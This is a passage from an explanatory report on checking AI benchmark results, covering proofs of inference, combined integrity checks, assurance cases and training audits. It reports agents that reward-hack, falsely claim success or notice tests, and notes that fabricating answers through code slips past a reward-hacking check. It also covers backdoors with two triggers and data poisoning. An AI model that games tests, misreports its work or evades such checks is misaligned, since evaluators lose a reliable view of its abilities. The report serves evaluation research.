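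The evidence also depends on the security of the hardware. Everyone has to trust the vendor, in this case Amazon, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several vendors would make a result harder to forge, but a break in any one vendor's hardware could then expose the weights and the test items.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

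A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else, and it doesn't depend on a chip vendor. Suppose a tiny model computes y = wx + b, where the weights w and b are secret. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and claims that the input 3 gives the output 7. The proof shows that the developer knows two numbers that have this hash and satisfy 3w + b = 7. Many pairs satisfy the equation, but in practice the developer can't find more than one that also has the published hash.

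The outputs can still reveal information about the model. If the developer also published that the input 5 gives 11, anyone could work out that w = 2 and b = 1. Solving for a large model's weights is harder, but a rival could train an imitation on its published outputs.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply such proofs to whole benchmarks. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no conversation between the two sides. The method works as follows:

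1. Software converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic constraints that a correct run must satisfy. It also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer commits to the weights W by publishing their hash, H(W).
3. The developer runs the model on each test input x in the usual way and records the output.
4. For each output, the developer generates a proof that weights with the hash H(W) turn x into that output.
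5. The developer combines the proofs into a claim about accuracy.

South and colleagues describe three ways to do the last step. The simplest is to publish all the proofs and outputs together. Anyone can then check the proofs, confirm that they have the same H(W), compare the outputs with the gold labels and calculate the accuracy. They should also check that no item is missing, since a developer could raise the score by leaving out failures. The second way adds a proof that confirms all the individual proofs are valid and collects their outputs, but this requires more computation and still reveals the outputs. The third and most private way is a custom circuit that also grades the outputs and reveals only the final accuracy.

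The weights stay private in all three cases, but the model's general architecture is revealed. A bundle lets outsiders look for problems that the average hides. For example, they could discover that a face recognition system with good overall accuracy is much less accurate for some groups of people.

The method also depends on public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could undermine the proofs. South and colleagues use parameters that many people generated together, which are safe as long as at least one person deleted their share.

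After the evaluation, users can challenge the developer to prove that the evaluated model produced a particular reply. If 20% of replies come from a substitute model, 14 randomly chosen challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one of those replies. A challenge detects the substitute only if the evaluated model would have given a different reply, so challenges work better on long replies than on single-letter answers.

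### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues measured the cost of proving a single output for small models.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older kind of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |
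| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |

The time a proof takes depends on how many operations the model performs, which is why a proof for nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as one for an image generator with four times its parameters. A language model needs a proof for every token. Even for a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers, the nanoGPT proofs would have taken 32 days if run one after another.

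Specialised systems soon handled larger models. *DiFR* (2025) cites figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, which took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a model with 13 billion parameters and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes one, from the AI company Anthropic and several academic and industry partners, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the other.

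| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
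| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads have different baselines, and the systems' developers reported all the figures. The progress is still considerable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model.

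At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving a run of 500 questions of that length would cost $32, which many publishers could afford. One GPU would need about 13 hours to produce some 70 GB of proofs, and one processor core would need 2.6 hours to check them. But each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely, a number that 40 such tests would reach.

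Spot checks need even less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value of the calculation and reveals only those along one path through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. A single spot check gives a weaker guarantee, because a cheating provider may pass by chance.

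FlashProve and Sable also prove runs of a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. Both systems replace it with exact integer arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. For two newer Qwen models, scores on MMLU and a maths test stayed within 1.7 points of the ordinary versions' scores. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. A publisher who wants a proven score therefore has to test the integer version and report its result.

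The two systems also differ in how much of a reply they cover. Sable covers every token, the sampling and the stopping rule. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks only one token by default, does not check random sampling, and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. One token is enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, but not when a model reasons at length. Cutting a reply short can also lower a model's score, as the faulty stop sequence in RedSage-Bench did.

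Neither system proves a benchmark score by itself. Anyone can grade the replies if they and the test items are public, but if they are secret, the publisher also has to prove the grading, which may mean proving that a second language model was run as reported. Results from agents are harder to prove because the proof takes web pages and program outputs as inputs, and someone could have fabricated them.

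### Accurate proofs of misleading scores

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 120 of a test's 200 questions and solves 60 of the other 80. It scores 180 out of 200, or 90%, but its accuracy on new questions is 75%. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the committed weights produced 180 outputs that match the gold labels, not whether the model had memorised the answers or solved the questions. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could fit a model to the benchmark, serve exactly that model and pass every check. A proof also wouldn't detect wrong gold labels or badly chosen output limits.

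A developer can also test ten variants and publish a valid proof for only the best one. The proven statement is true, but the score is biased upward because it was selected as the highest of ten, and the proof contains no record of the other nine runs.

To reveal unreported runs, somebody has to register every run before it starts, with hashes of the model, the test items and the settings, and record the outcome afterwards, even if the run crashed. Readers could then count the attempts. The public log in *Attestable Audits* is close to such a register, though Schnabl and colleagues designed it for publishing results. Their security analysis excludes attacks that only block communication, so a developer could still keep a bad result out of the log by cutting the enclave's connection.

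Each new enclave needs a fresh copy of the encrypted test items, so the auditor can prevent unreported runs by counting the copies and refusing to send another until the previous result is in the log. This works only while the items are secret. With a public benchmark, a developer can run the test privately as often as it likes and register only the final run.

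## Combining indicators and checking the checks

A tester who has measured several indicators still has to decide whether to trust the score. The indicators may disagree, and any of them may be wrong, so the decision depends on how the tester combines them and how well each one works.

### Averages, weakest links and all-pass rules

Suppose a tester rates six parts of a test procedure from 0 (failed) to 1 (sound). There are three common ways to turn the ratings into a verdict:

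- An average adds the ratings and divides by six.
- A weakest-link rule takes the lowest rating.
- An all-pass rule sets a threshold for each rating and accepts the score only if every rating reaches its threshold.

Averaging the indicators lets strengths in one part of a test make up for failures in another, which is wrong when the result depends on every part working. On RedSage-Bench, a stop sequence cut off Qwen3.6's answers before they reached the grader, so the reported score of 0.0% contained no information about the model. The test could still have earned full marks for five of its six parts, including new items and correct labels, and averaged 0.83.

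A weakest-link rule would have given that run a rating of 0. The rule shows where to start repairs, but it ignores everything except the worst part, so a test with one weak part gets the same rating as a test with six equally weak parts. It also exaggerates problems when the ratings are noisy, for the same reason that picking the best of several results exaggerates a model's ability. If all six parts deserve 0.80 and each rating has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest rating will average about 0.74.

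Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, combined two of these rules in a rubric for machine learning systems at Google. The rubric has 28 tests, seven in each of four sections: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. It concerns readiness for production in general, and only some of the tests are about evaluation. A team calculates its score as follows:

1. It gets half a point for each test that it carries out by hand, if it documents and distributes the results.
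2. It gets a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly.
3. It adds up the points within each section.
4. Its final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

A team with section totals of 6, 5, 5 and 1.5 scores 1.5, the lowest of the four, which the rubric describes as a first pass at basic readiness. The average, 4.4, would have fallen in the band for strong testing, suitable for critical systems. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four sections important. They admit that one person's work often won't raise the final score.

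Within a section, however, the points are added together, so a team can automate six of the seven monitoring tests, skip the one that checks whether the model gets the same input values in use as in training, and still score 6. If its other sections are as strong, its overall score is also 6, which counts as exceptional. Breck and colleagues call the skipped test perhaps the most important of all, and it was one of the least common among the 36 teams they interviewed.

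### Four checks on a recorded pass

An all-pass rule can also apply to single results. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, trust a recorded result only if it passes four checks:

- Competence: the benchmark's own grader, run again on the saved output, gives the same verdict.
- Reward hacking: the agent's answers can be traced to computation it carried out or material it was allowed to use.
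- Deception: the agent's final message doesn't make a serious false claim of success.
- Reliability: five further runs all land in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

The four findings (a wrong answer, an unearned pass, a false claim and an unstable result) are reported separately, not averaged, because each calls for a different response. They appear beside the recorded score, which stays unchanged.

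Sediqin and colleagues applied the checks to five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and to five agents on Terminal-Bench. For Terminal-Bench they used public leaderboard runs, and the recorded run was the earliest of the five. The table shows how many recorded passes failed each check, and some failed more than one.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
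| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed competence | 34 | 24 |
| Failed reward hacking | 31 | 19 |
| Failed deception | 7 | 12 |
| Failed reliability | 20 | 68 |
| Passed all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The checks mostly caught different passes. If failing one check had been independent of failing another, about 22 passes on Agents' Last Exam would have survived, close to the actual 19. Most rejections also didn't depend on a language model's judgment. The competence and reliability checks, which use fixed rules, rejected 50 of the 65 untrusted passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench.

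Some of the 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam that failed these checks may have been genuine. The competence check rejects a pass if nobody can run the grader again offline, but that is missing evidence, not evidence of a fault. Without those cases, the trusted share rises to 25.7%. The reliability check is also strict. An agent that honestly solves a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of five identical results on a pass-or-fail test, so a genuine pass can fail this check because the agent may not repeat it.

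The reliability check is too lenient in one respect. It compares the repeated runs only with each other, not with the recorded result, so a recorded pass can count as reliable even when all five repeats fail. Requiring agreement with the recorded band would lower the trusted share on Agents' Last Exam to 21.4%, or 18 passes.

### The cost of requiring every check to pass

False alarms accumulate when a test must pass every check. If a sound test has a 5% chance of failing each of six independent checks, it has a 73.5% chance (0.95⁶) of passing all six, so 26.5% of sound tests are flagged.

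A tester could reduce the false alarms by tightening each check or by requiring at least two checks to fail before raising an alarm. The table compares these options for a test with a single fault that only one of the six checks can detect. That check catches the fault 80% of the time at its original threshold. The second row assumes that the check's readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread for sound and faulty tests.

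| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per check | Sound tests flagged | Faulty tests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 5% | 26.5% | 84.5% |
| Any failure | 0.85% | 5% | 56% |
| At least two failures | 5% | 3.3% | 18.5% |

Requiring two checks to fail before flagging a problem works badly here because the checks detect different faults. If the only problem is a wrong answer key, a check on output length will probably still pass. Voting makes more sense when several checks measure the same thing, such as three graders judging one answer.

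The 26.5% figure is also correct only if the six alarms are independent. If the same harmless cause always triggered all six, the rule would flag only 5% of sound tests. Real checks probably fall in between. For example, an unusual answer format could raise both the invalid-response rate and the disagreement between extractors.

The best compromise is usually to let any failure start an investigation without automatically rejecting the score. The tester then investigates about a quarter of sound tests and, if the investigations correctly clear nine out of ten false alarms, rejects 2.7% of sound tests. Some indicators don't belong in a pass-or-fail rule. For example, if a tester knows a grader's error rates, correcting the score and widening its interval is better than discarding the score.

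### When the check is faulty

Indicators come from software and data, so they can go wrong in the same ways as scores. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, document this in their own work. They were auditing safety benchmarks by editing the test items and watching how the scores changed. Edits to the format or wording should make little difference, while edits to the attribute that the benchmark is about may matter a lot. They summarised the results as a ratio:

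R = Δ_attribute / max(Δ_format, Δ_wording, 0.01)

Each Δ is the average size of the change in score, and 0.01 prevents division by zero. Li and colleagues found five ways in which such an audit can fail without any sign in the reported numbers:

- The edits never reach the model. One type of edit changed a setting that the scoring software ignored, so for two benchmarks it had no effect on any item. A check of a different part of the software had put the share of ineffective edits at 0.2% and 1.8%.
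- The extraction software misreads the answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Edits that changed the style of the answers then seemed to change the model's ability.
- The scoring breaks the benchmark's rules. A score of 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which tests for social stereotypes, looked like near-perfect fairness. The software had treated the stereotyped sentences as correct, so the score meant the opposite.
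- The confidence intervals ignore pairing. The software drew separate random samples of the original and edited items, which lost the connection between two versions of the same item.
- The metric doesn't suit the benchmark. BBQ tests whether a model's answers stay the same when the people described belong to a different group, so a fair model should have a low R. On other benchmarks, a low R suggests that something is wrong.

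Fixing one of these faults created another. The new scoring software looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most probable next tokens. On most items of ToxiGen, a test about hateful text, neither answer was among them, so the software fell back on a default. Edits to format and wording then had exactly zero effect, while Δ_attribute was 0.2. The formula would give an R of 20, which looks like an excellent result. Li and colleagues noticed the bug only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

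They propose a gate with six requirements:

1. Fewer than 20% of the edits fail to reach the scorer, and any pattern-matching software can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's score on the original items beats a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors.
3. The larger of Δ_format and Δ_wording is at least 0.02.
4. The confidence intervals keep the two versions of each item together.
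5. The report states whether the score should change or stay the same when the attribute changes.
6. Every repair to the scoring comes with an inspection of its output and a software test that fails on the old bug.

Li and colleagues applied the gate to ten combinations of two models and five benchmarks. Three combinations were ineligible, three used scorers that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical requirement and two were "exploratory". No combination could reach "confirmatory", the highest status, because the last two requirements were still only proposals. As they make clear, the lack of confirmatory results is therefore not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks.

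The study is also small, with two 7-billion-parameter models, 200 items per benchmark and one random seed. It shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. Some of the thresholds look generous too. The 0.02 in the third requirement is well below 0.07, which is about two standard errors of an ordinary score on 200 items.

Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a history of every bug they find, including how it affected the reported numbers and whether they fixed it. The history would help readers judge how hard the auditors looked for bugs, although it can only include the bugs they noticed.

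Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, separates two questions about any check: whether it ran properly on the intended output, and whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. Logs can show whether a check ran properly, but testing whether it can judge the work requires cases with known answers. Sediqin and colleagues created such cases by inserting correct answers into runs that their reward-hacking check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which the agent's own code had written it, so it catches crude fabrication but misses nearly all fabrication that passes through a program.

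Repeating a check can also show how much its results vary. In one set of repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unstable results on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In another set, on 50 of the same tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found 23 unstable tasks (46.0%), where they would have expected about 13. They report both results and recommend more repeats.

### Ticked boxes and optimised indicators

The ML Test Score gives points for running a test, whatever the result. A checklist for test integrity can have the same weakness. An entry such as "contamination checked: yes" could describe a thorough search of the training data or a weak statistical test on 200 items. A useful entry gives the method, the number of items examined, the result and the size of fault that the check could have missed. When a random sample contains no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate. BenchJack's checklist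 of flaws is more credible than most because the program backs its findings with working exploits.

Checklists can still be valuable when they lead people to measure something. One team told Breck and colleagues that its speech system couldn't be biased because it only processed "vectors of numbers". When asked whether it had tested the system on African American Vernacular English, the team agreed it had missed something. Several other teams assumed a larger service would catch problems in their data, although that service might have had different requirements.

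An indicator also becomes less informative when developers optimise for it. Suppose 10% of tests are faulty, and an indicator catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Then only 2.3% of the tests that pass are faulty. If developers learn to avoid detection and the indicator catches only 20% of faulty tests, that figure rises to 8.6%. This is close to the 10% rate among all tests, so a pass is almost no evidence that a test is sound, even though the indicator flags fewer tests and the field seems to be improving.

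This can happen without dishonesty. A developer who wants fewer invalid responses might change the extraction software so that it always picks a letter, which lowers the indicator but makes the software misread more answers. Similarly, training agents against the reward-hacking check could teach them to write fabricated answers through code, where the check rarely finds them.

Jarmak describes how a measure can keep rising after the quality it stands for has peaked, and advises watching the relationship between the two. Testers could regularly compare a quick indicator with a slower, independent check on a random sample. Keeping some checks secret also helps, but outsiders then can't examine them. Indicators that are hard to fake, such as scores on new items, should remain more reliable than those that depend on how a response looks.

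### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers language models. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. It invited comments until 31 March and doesn't appear to have issued a final version. The draft covers three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In comments on the draft, Princeton researchers asked for reliability to be an objective in its own right, because the draft concentrates on measuring capabilities.

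NIST's later drafts include *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, which describes how organisations can design assessments for their own needs. Another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for consultation in November, and the consultation runs until 22 February. Uplift means how much an AI system adds to what its user could already do. The NIST centre behind AI 800-2 has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

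The July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the AI 800-2 draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. Besides separate items for tuning and human checks of automatic graders, it asks them to:

- define what they are measuring before they develop or run the test
- start with small runs to find bugs
- keep full logs from both the tested model and any model that grades it
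- record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all settings
- state whether the model's safeguards were on
- report uncertainty, and any signs that the model recognised the test
- check transcript scanners against human judgments too

The document does not cover interpreting results or designing new tests. It leaves tests of agents mostly to other guides, though it says many of its practices apply to them. It gives no rule for combining its checks, and it describes which ones evaluators with little money should do first as an open question. This is a serious gap, because evaluators who can't afford every check have to guess which ones matter most.

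The European Union's guidance is more closely tied to law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

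The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has summarised other parts of the appendix. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that signatories must use the best available methods to bring out a model's abilities and must minimise deception by the model during the test. These methods should match what people who might misuse the model could do. According to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories also need independent outside evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts to find evaluators have failed. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal values, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions.

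This goes further than the other two documents in one respect, which is important because many indicators need access that only the developer can give. Much still depends on what counts as "adequate" access and "reasonable" efforts.

In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations are binding, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. Li and colleagues point out that the Act requires documented evidence from evaluations but doesn't prescribe any particular academic benchmark.

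### Indicators and their limits

| Indicator | Fault addressed | Access needed | What a good reading leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap with training data | Contamination | Training data and test items | That the data contain no paraphrases or translations |
| Completion of a canary string | Contamination | The model's text output | That no copies without the string were in the data |
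| Gap between old and new items | Contamination, tuning to the test | The model and matched new items | That a small inflation is absent, or that the new items were equally hard |
| Invalid-response rate | Format and extraction faults | Stored responses | That the software read the valid responses correctly |
| Share of responses that ended early without an answer | Short limits, bad stop sequences | Responses and the reason each one ended | That the prompt and sampling settings suited the model |
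| Disagreement between two extractors | Extraction faults | Stored responses | That the extractors don't share a mistake |
| Score under a second harness | Faults in running the model | The model and test items | That the harnesses don't share a fault |
| Fault rate in a random sample of items | Wrong labels, ambiguous items, bad software tests | Test items and expert reviewers | That the reviewers recognised every fault |
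| Grader's false-accept and false-reject rates | Grading errors | Human judgments for each model | That the human judgments were right |
| Confidence interval | Sampling error | Scores on individual items | That the publisher didn't select the best of several results |
| Number of variants and settings tried | Selective reporting | The developer's complete logs | That no runs are missing from the logs |
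| Scores of idle and attacking agents | Exploitable grading | The test environment and grader | That a better attacker would also fail |
| Integrity gap | Cheated or otherwise unearned passes | Transcripts | That the scanner found every exploit |
| Rate of stated evaluation awareness | Changed behaviour under test | Transcripts | That the model didn't recognise the test silently |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Unstable results | The model and test environment | That the stable result is correct |
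| Hash commitment | Later changes to the plan or logs | A public log and the revealed files | That the original files were true |
| Enclave attestation or zero-knowledge proof | Substitution of the model or invention of its outputs | The signed statement or proof | That the test was new to the model, well designed and correctly labelled |

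## How checks on testing relate to checks on training

Checks on training give evidence about which data developers used, what they did to it, and whether the training program ran as described. Checks on testing give evidence about whether testers measured the finished model properly. Either set of checks can pass while the other fails.

| Checks on training | Checks on testing | What a reader learns from the score | What to do next |
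|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Probably how well a properly trained model performs on items like those in the test | Look for faults that neither set of checks covers |
| Pass | Fail | Very little, so performance is unknown | Repair the test, then grade or run it again |
| Fail | Pass | How the model performs on such items, including any damage that shows up there | Look for defects that the test items wouldn't trigger |
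| Fail | Fail | Very little, and there is a separate reason to distrust the model | Repair the test first, because without it nobody can tell if retraining helped |

Qwen3.6's 0.0% on RedSage-Bench belongs in the second row if its developers trained the model properly.

Faulty training is often easier to notice than faulty testing. A model trained on mislabelled examples will usually make more mistakes on ordinary items, and a sound test will show this even if nobody has inspected the data. The test won't show the cause, though, because a low score could also come from too little data or a poor choice of model. Training records help to tell these apart.

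A sound test can still miss a defect that only rare inputs trigger. Suppose a defect appears on one input in 100,000. A random test of 1,000 items has about a 1% chance of including such an input, and one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. In a service that handles a million requests a day, the defect would appear about ten times a day.

Some hidden defects, such as backdoors, are deliberate. A backdoor is bad behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how an attacker could require two triggers at once, for example American-style code and the name of a particular company. The backdoor would then probably not activate during the developer's own tests.

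### How much a passed test lowers the chance of a defect

In a constructed example, a model has a 20% chance of a serious defect before anyone tests it. A sound test passes 10% of defective models and 90% of good ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are defective and 800 are good, so the test passes 20 defective models and 720 good ones. A model that passes therefore has a 20/740 chance of a defect, or 2.7%.

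Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the test is broken and passes everything, perhaps because the grader accepts empty answers. Averaged over both possibilities, the test passes 37% of defective models and 93% of good ones. Of the 818 models that pass, 74 are defective, so a model that passes has a 9.0% chance of being defective.

A check on training can lower the chance that a model entering the test is defective. For example, if 20% of models are defective, a check that clears 90% of good models and 19% of defective ones would lower that share to 5% among the models it clears. The table shows the chance that a model is defective after it has passed the test.

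| Chance of a defect before the test | Test is surely sound | 30% chance that the test passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the chance of a defect divided by the chance of no defect. If the test passes a share d of defective models and a share g of good ones, then

odds after a pass = odds before the test × d/g

A check on training changes the odds of a defect before the test, while a check on testing changes the estimate of d/g. If the test passes everything, d/g is 1, and a pass doesn't change the chance of a defect. In the table, a training check combined with a doubtful test (2.1%) does slightly better than a sound test alone (2.7%), but that depends on the numbers chosen. Even an excellent training check can't replace the test, because it doesn't show whether the model answers 70% or 90% of questions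 correctly.

Testers can learn more about d/g by running the test on a model they know is defective. If that model fails, the test doesn't pass everything, and the 9.0% in the example falls back to 2.7%. If the model passes, the chance that the test is broken rises from 30% to 81%. The check takes little effort, but it works only for defects like the one in the known model.

### Checking and proving the training run

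An audit of the training data has to find very small amounts of bad material. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of the poisoned text. An attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data, to get enough past the filter. This assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger, which is a big extrapolation.

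Some poisoned data also look harmless. In one attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though it was given an exact description of the attack. They recommend planting known malicious samples to see if a filter still catches them. As with testing a known defective model, this reveals little about attacks that don't resemble the planted samples.

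Developers also need evidence that nobody interfered with training. A hash of the finished weights can show that nobody has since replaced the model. Hashing is harder to use during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

Developers could save snapshots of the weights during training, along with the data, settings and random seeds for each step. An auditor could then pick a stretch between two snapshots, repeat the training from the earlier one and check whether the result matches the later one. Storage is a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 2 terabytes, so saving a snapshot at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Saving every thousandth step would take 200 terabytes and leave 100 stretches to check. If somebody had tampered with one stretch, an auditor who repeated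 ten at random would have a 10% chance of including it.

The repeated run may also produce slightly different weights, even with the same data and no tampering. An auditor who allows for these differences gives an attacker some room to hide a change. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research on training runs that others can reproduce exactly.

A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a committed program turned committed data into a particular set of weights, but the computational overhead would be very high. At 40 times, roughly the lower end of Sable's overhead for proving ordinary use of a model, a two-month training run would take more than six years on the same machines. The proof would also not show whether the data contained a backdoor.

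To find backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne recommend both auditing the training data and examining the model's internal workings. In their view, tests that use only inputs and outputs are unlikely to detect backdoors.

### Separate arguments in an assurance case

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that data largely determine the behaviour of a machine learning component. Certifying one therefore requires evidence about the data and training as well as test results.

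An assurance case organises such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a broad claim, such as "this component is safe enough for this car", into narrower claims until each has its own evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely cited method for building one, developed at the University of York. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. The table shows how the third to fifth stages separate training from testing.

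| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | The data requirements are sufficient, and all the data meet them | Justification of the requirements, validation results, a log of how the team made the data |
| Model learning | The developers chose a suitable model and process, and the model meets the safety requirements in their own tests | Development log, internal test results |
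| Model verification | The model meets each safety requirement on data that the developers haven't used | Verification results |
| Model verification | The verification was independent of development | Verification log |

AMLAS treats good verification results and independent verification as two separate claims. This is sensible, because a model could meet every requirement on the verification data only because its developers had seen that data, and a reader couldn't tell this from the results alone.

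The faults described in earlier sections belong in several parts of an AMLAS case. Wrong gold labels fall under data management, where AMLAS suggests measures such as having experts check a subset. A bad stop sequence or output limit would probably fall under the claim that the test environment is representative of the operating environment. AMLAS requires evidence for that claim but doesn't elaborate on it, so a team has to work out for itself how to check its harness.

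Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. The system runs in a simulator and covers a deliberately narrow range of driving conditions, but the safety case was still large, with AMLAS calling for 34 pieces of evidence.

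Two of the lessons Borg and colleagues reported concern testing and model selection. Evaluating object detection was unintuitive enough that the team needed internal training, so people can misread results even when the test has run properly. The whole team also had to agree on important trade-offs in the formula for choosing between candidate models. Borg and colleagues published the system and the full safety case so that others could examine them. Their work shows that a separate team can follow the method, but a simulated demonstrator can't show whether following it makes real cars safer.

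Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, propose certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model. They define integrity separately for each, saying that the data should be protected from alteration, the training process should have its own integrity, and the packaged model should be tamper-proof. Their example for the process is a specification that includes training on adversarial inputs, which seems closer to robustness than to integrity.

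They tried the scheme on a program that detects malicious software. The property to certify was whether it still worked when an attacker altered the measurements it relied on:

- Data: a search found no poisoned samples in the training set, so this factor passed.
- Process: the developers had used neither of two required techniques for making the model more robust, so this factor failed.
- Model: the detector had to catch more than 95% of specially altered malicious samples. It caught none, so this factor failed.

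Separate verdicts on the process and the model are useful here because the failed process helps explain why the model failed. With only a verdict on the model, its developers would have had to guess the cause.

However, the scheme has no factor for the test procedure. A tester might also get a detection rate of exactly zero from software that swapped the labels "malicious" and "benign". The certificate would store the evidence, so somebody could investigate, but none of the three verdicts would prompt them to. A fourth factor for the test would fill this gap.

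The structure of AMLAS has changed little since 2021. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, keep the six stages and report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. They mainly consider traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. Recent industry-specific guidance includes Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), for the marine and offshore sector, and Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which appears on the UK nuclear regulator's website.

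### Keeping verification data independent

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) explains that "validation" in machine learning means the development team's own frequent checks during training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A statement that a model has been "validated" therefore doesn't show whether it was independently assessed unless the reader knows which meaning applies.

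AMLAS requires three datasets. The developers build the model with the development data, which cover the training and validation sets. They compare candidate models on the internal test data, often many times. No one runs a model on the verification data until the developers consider it ready for release.

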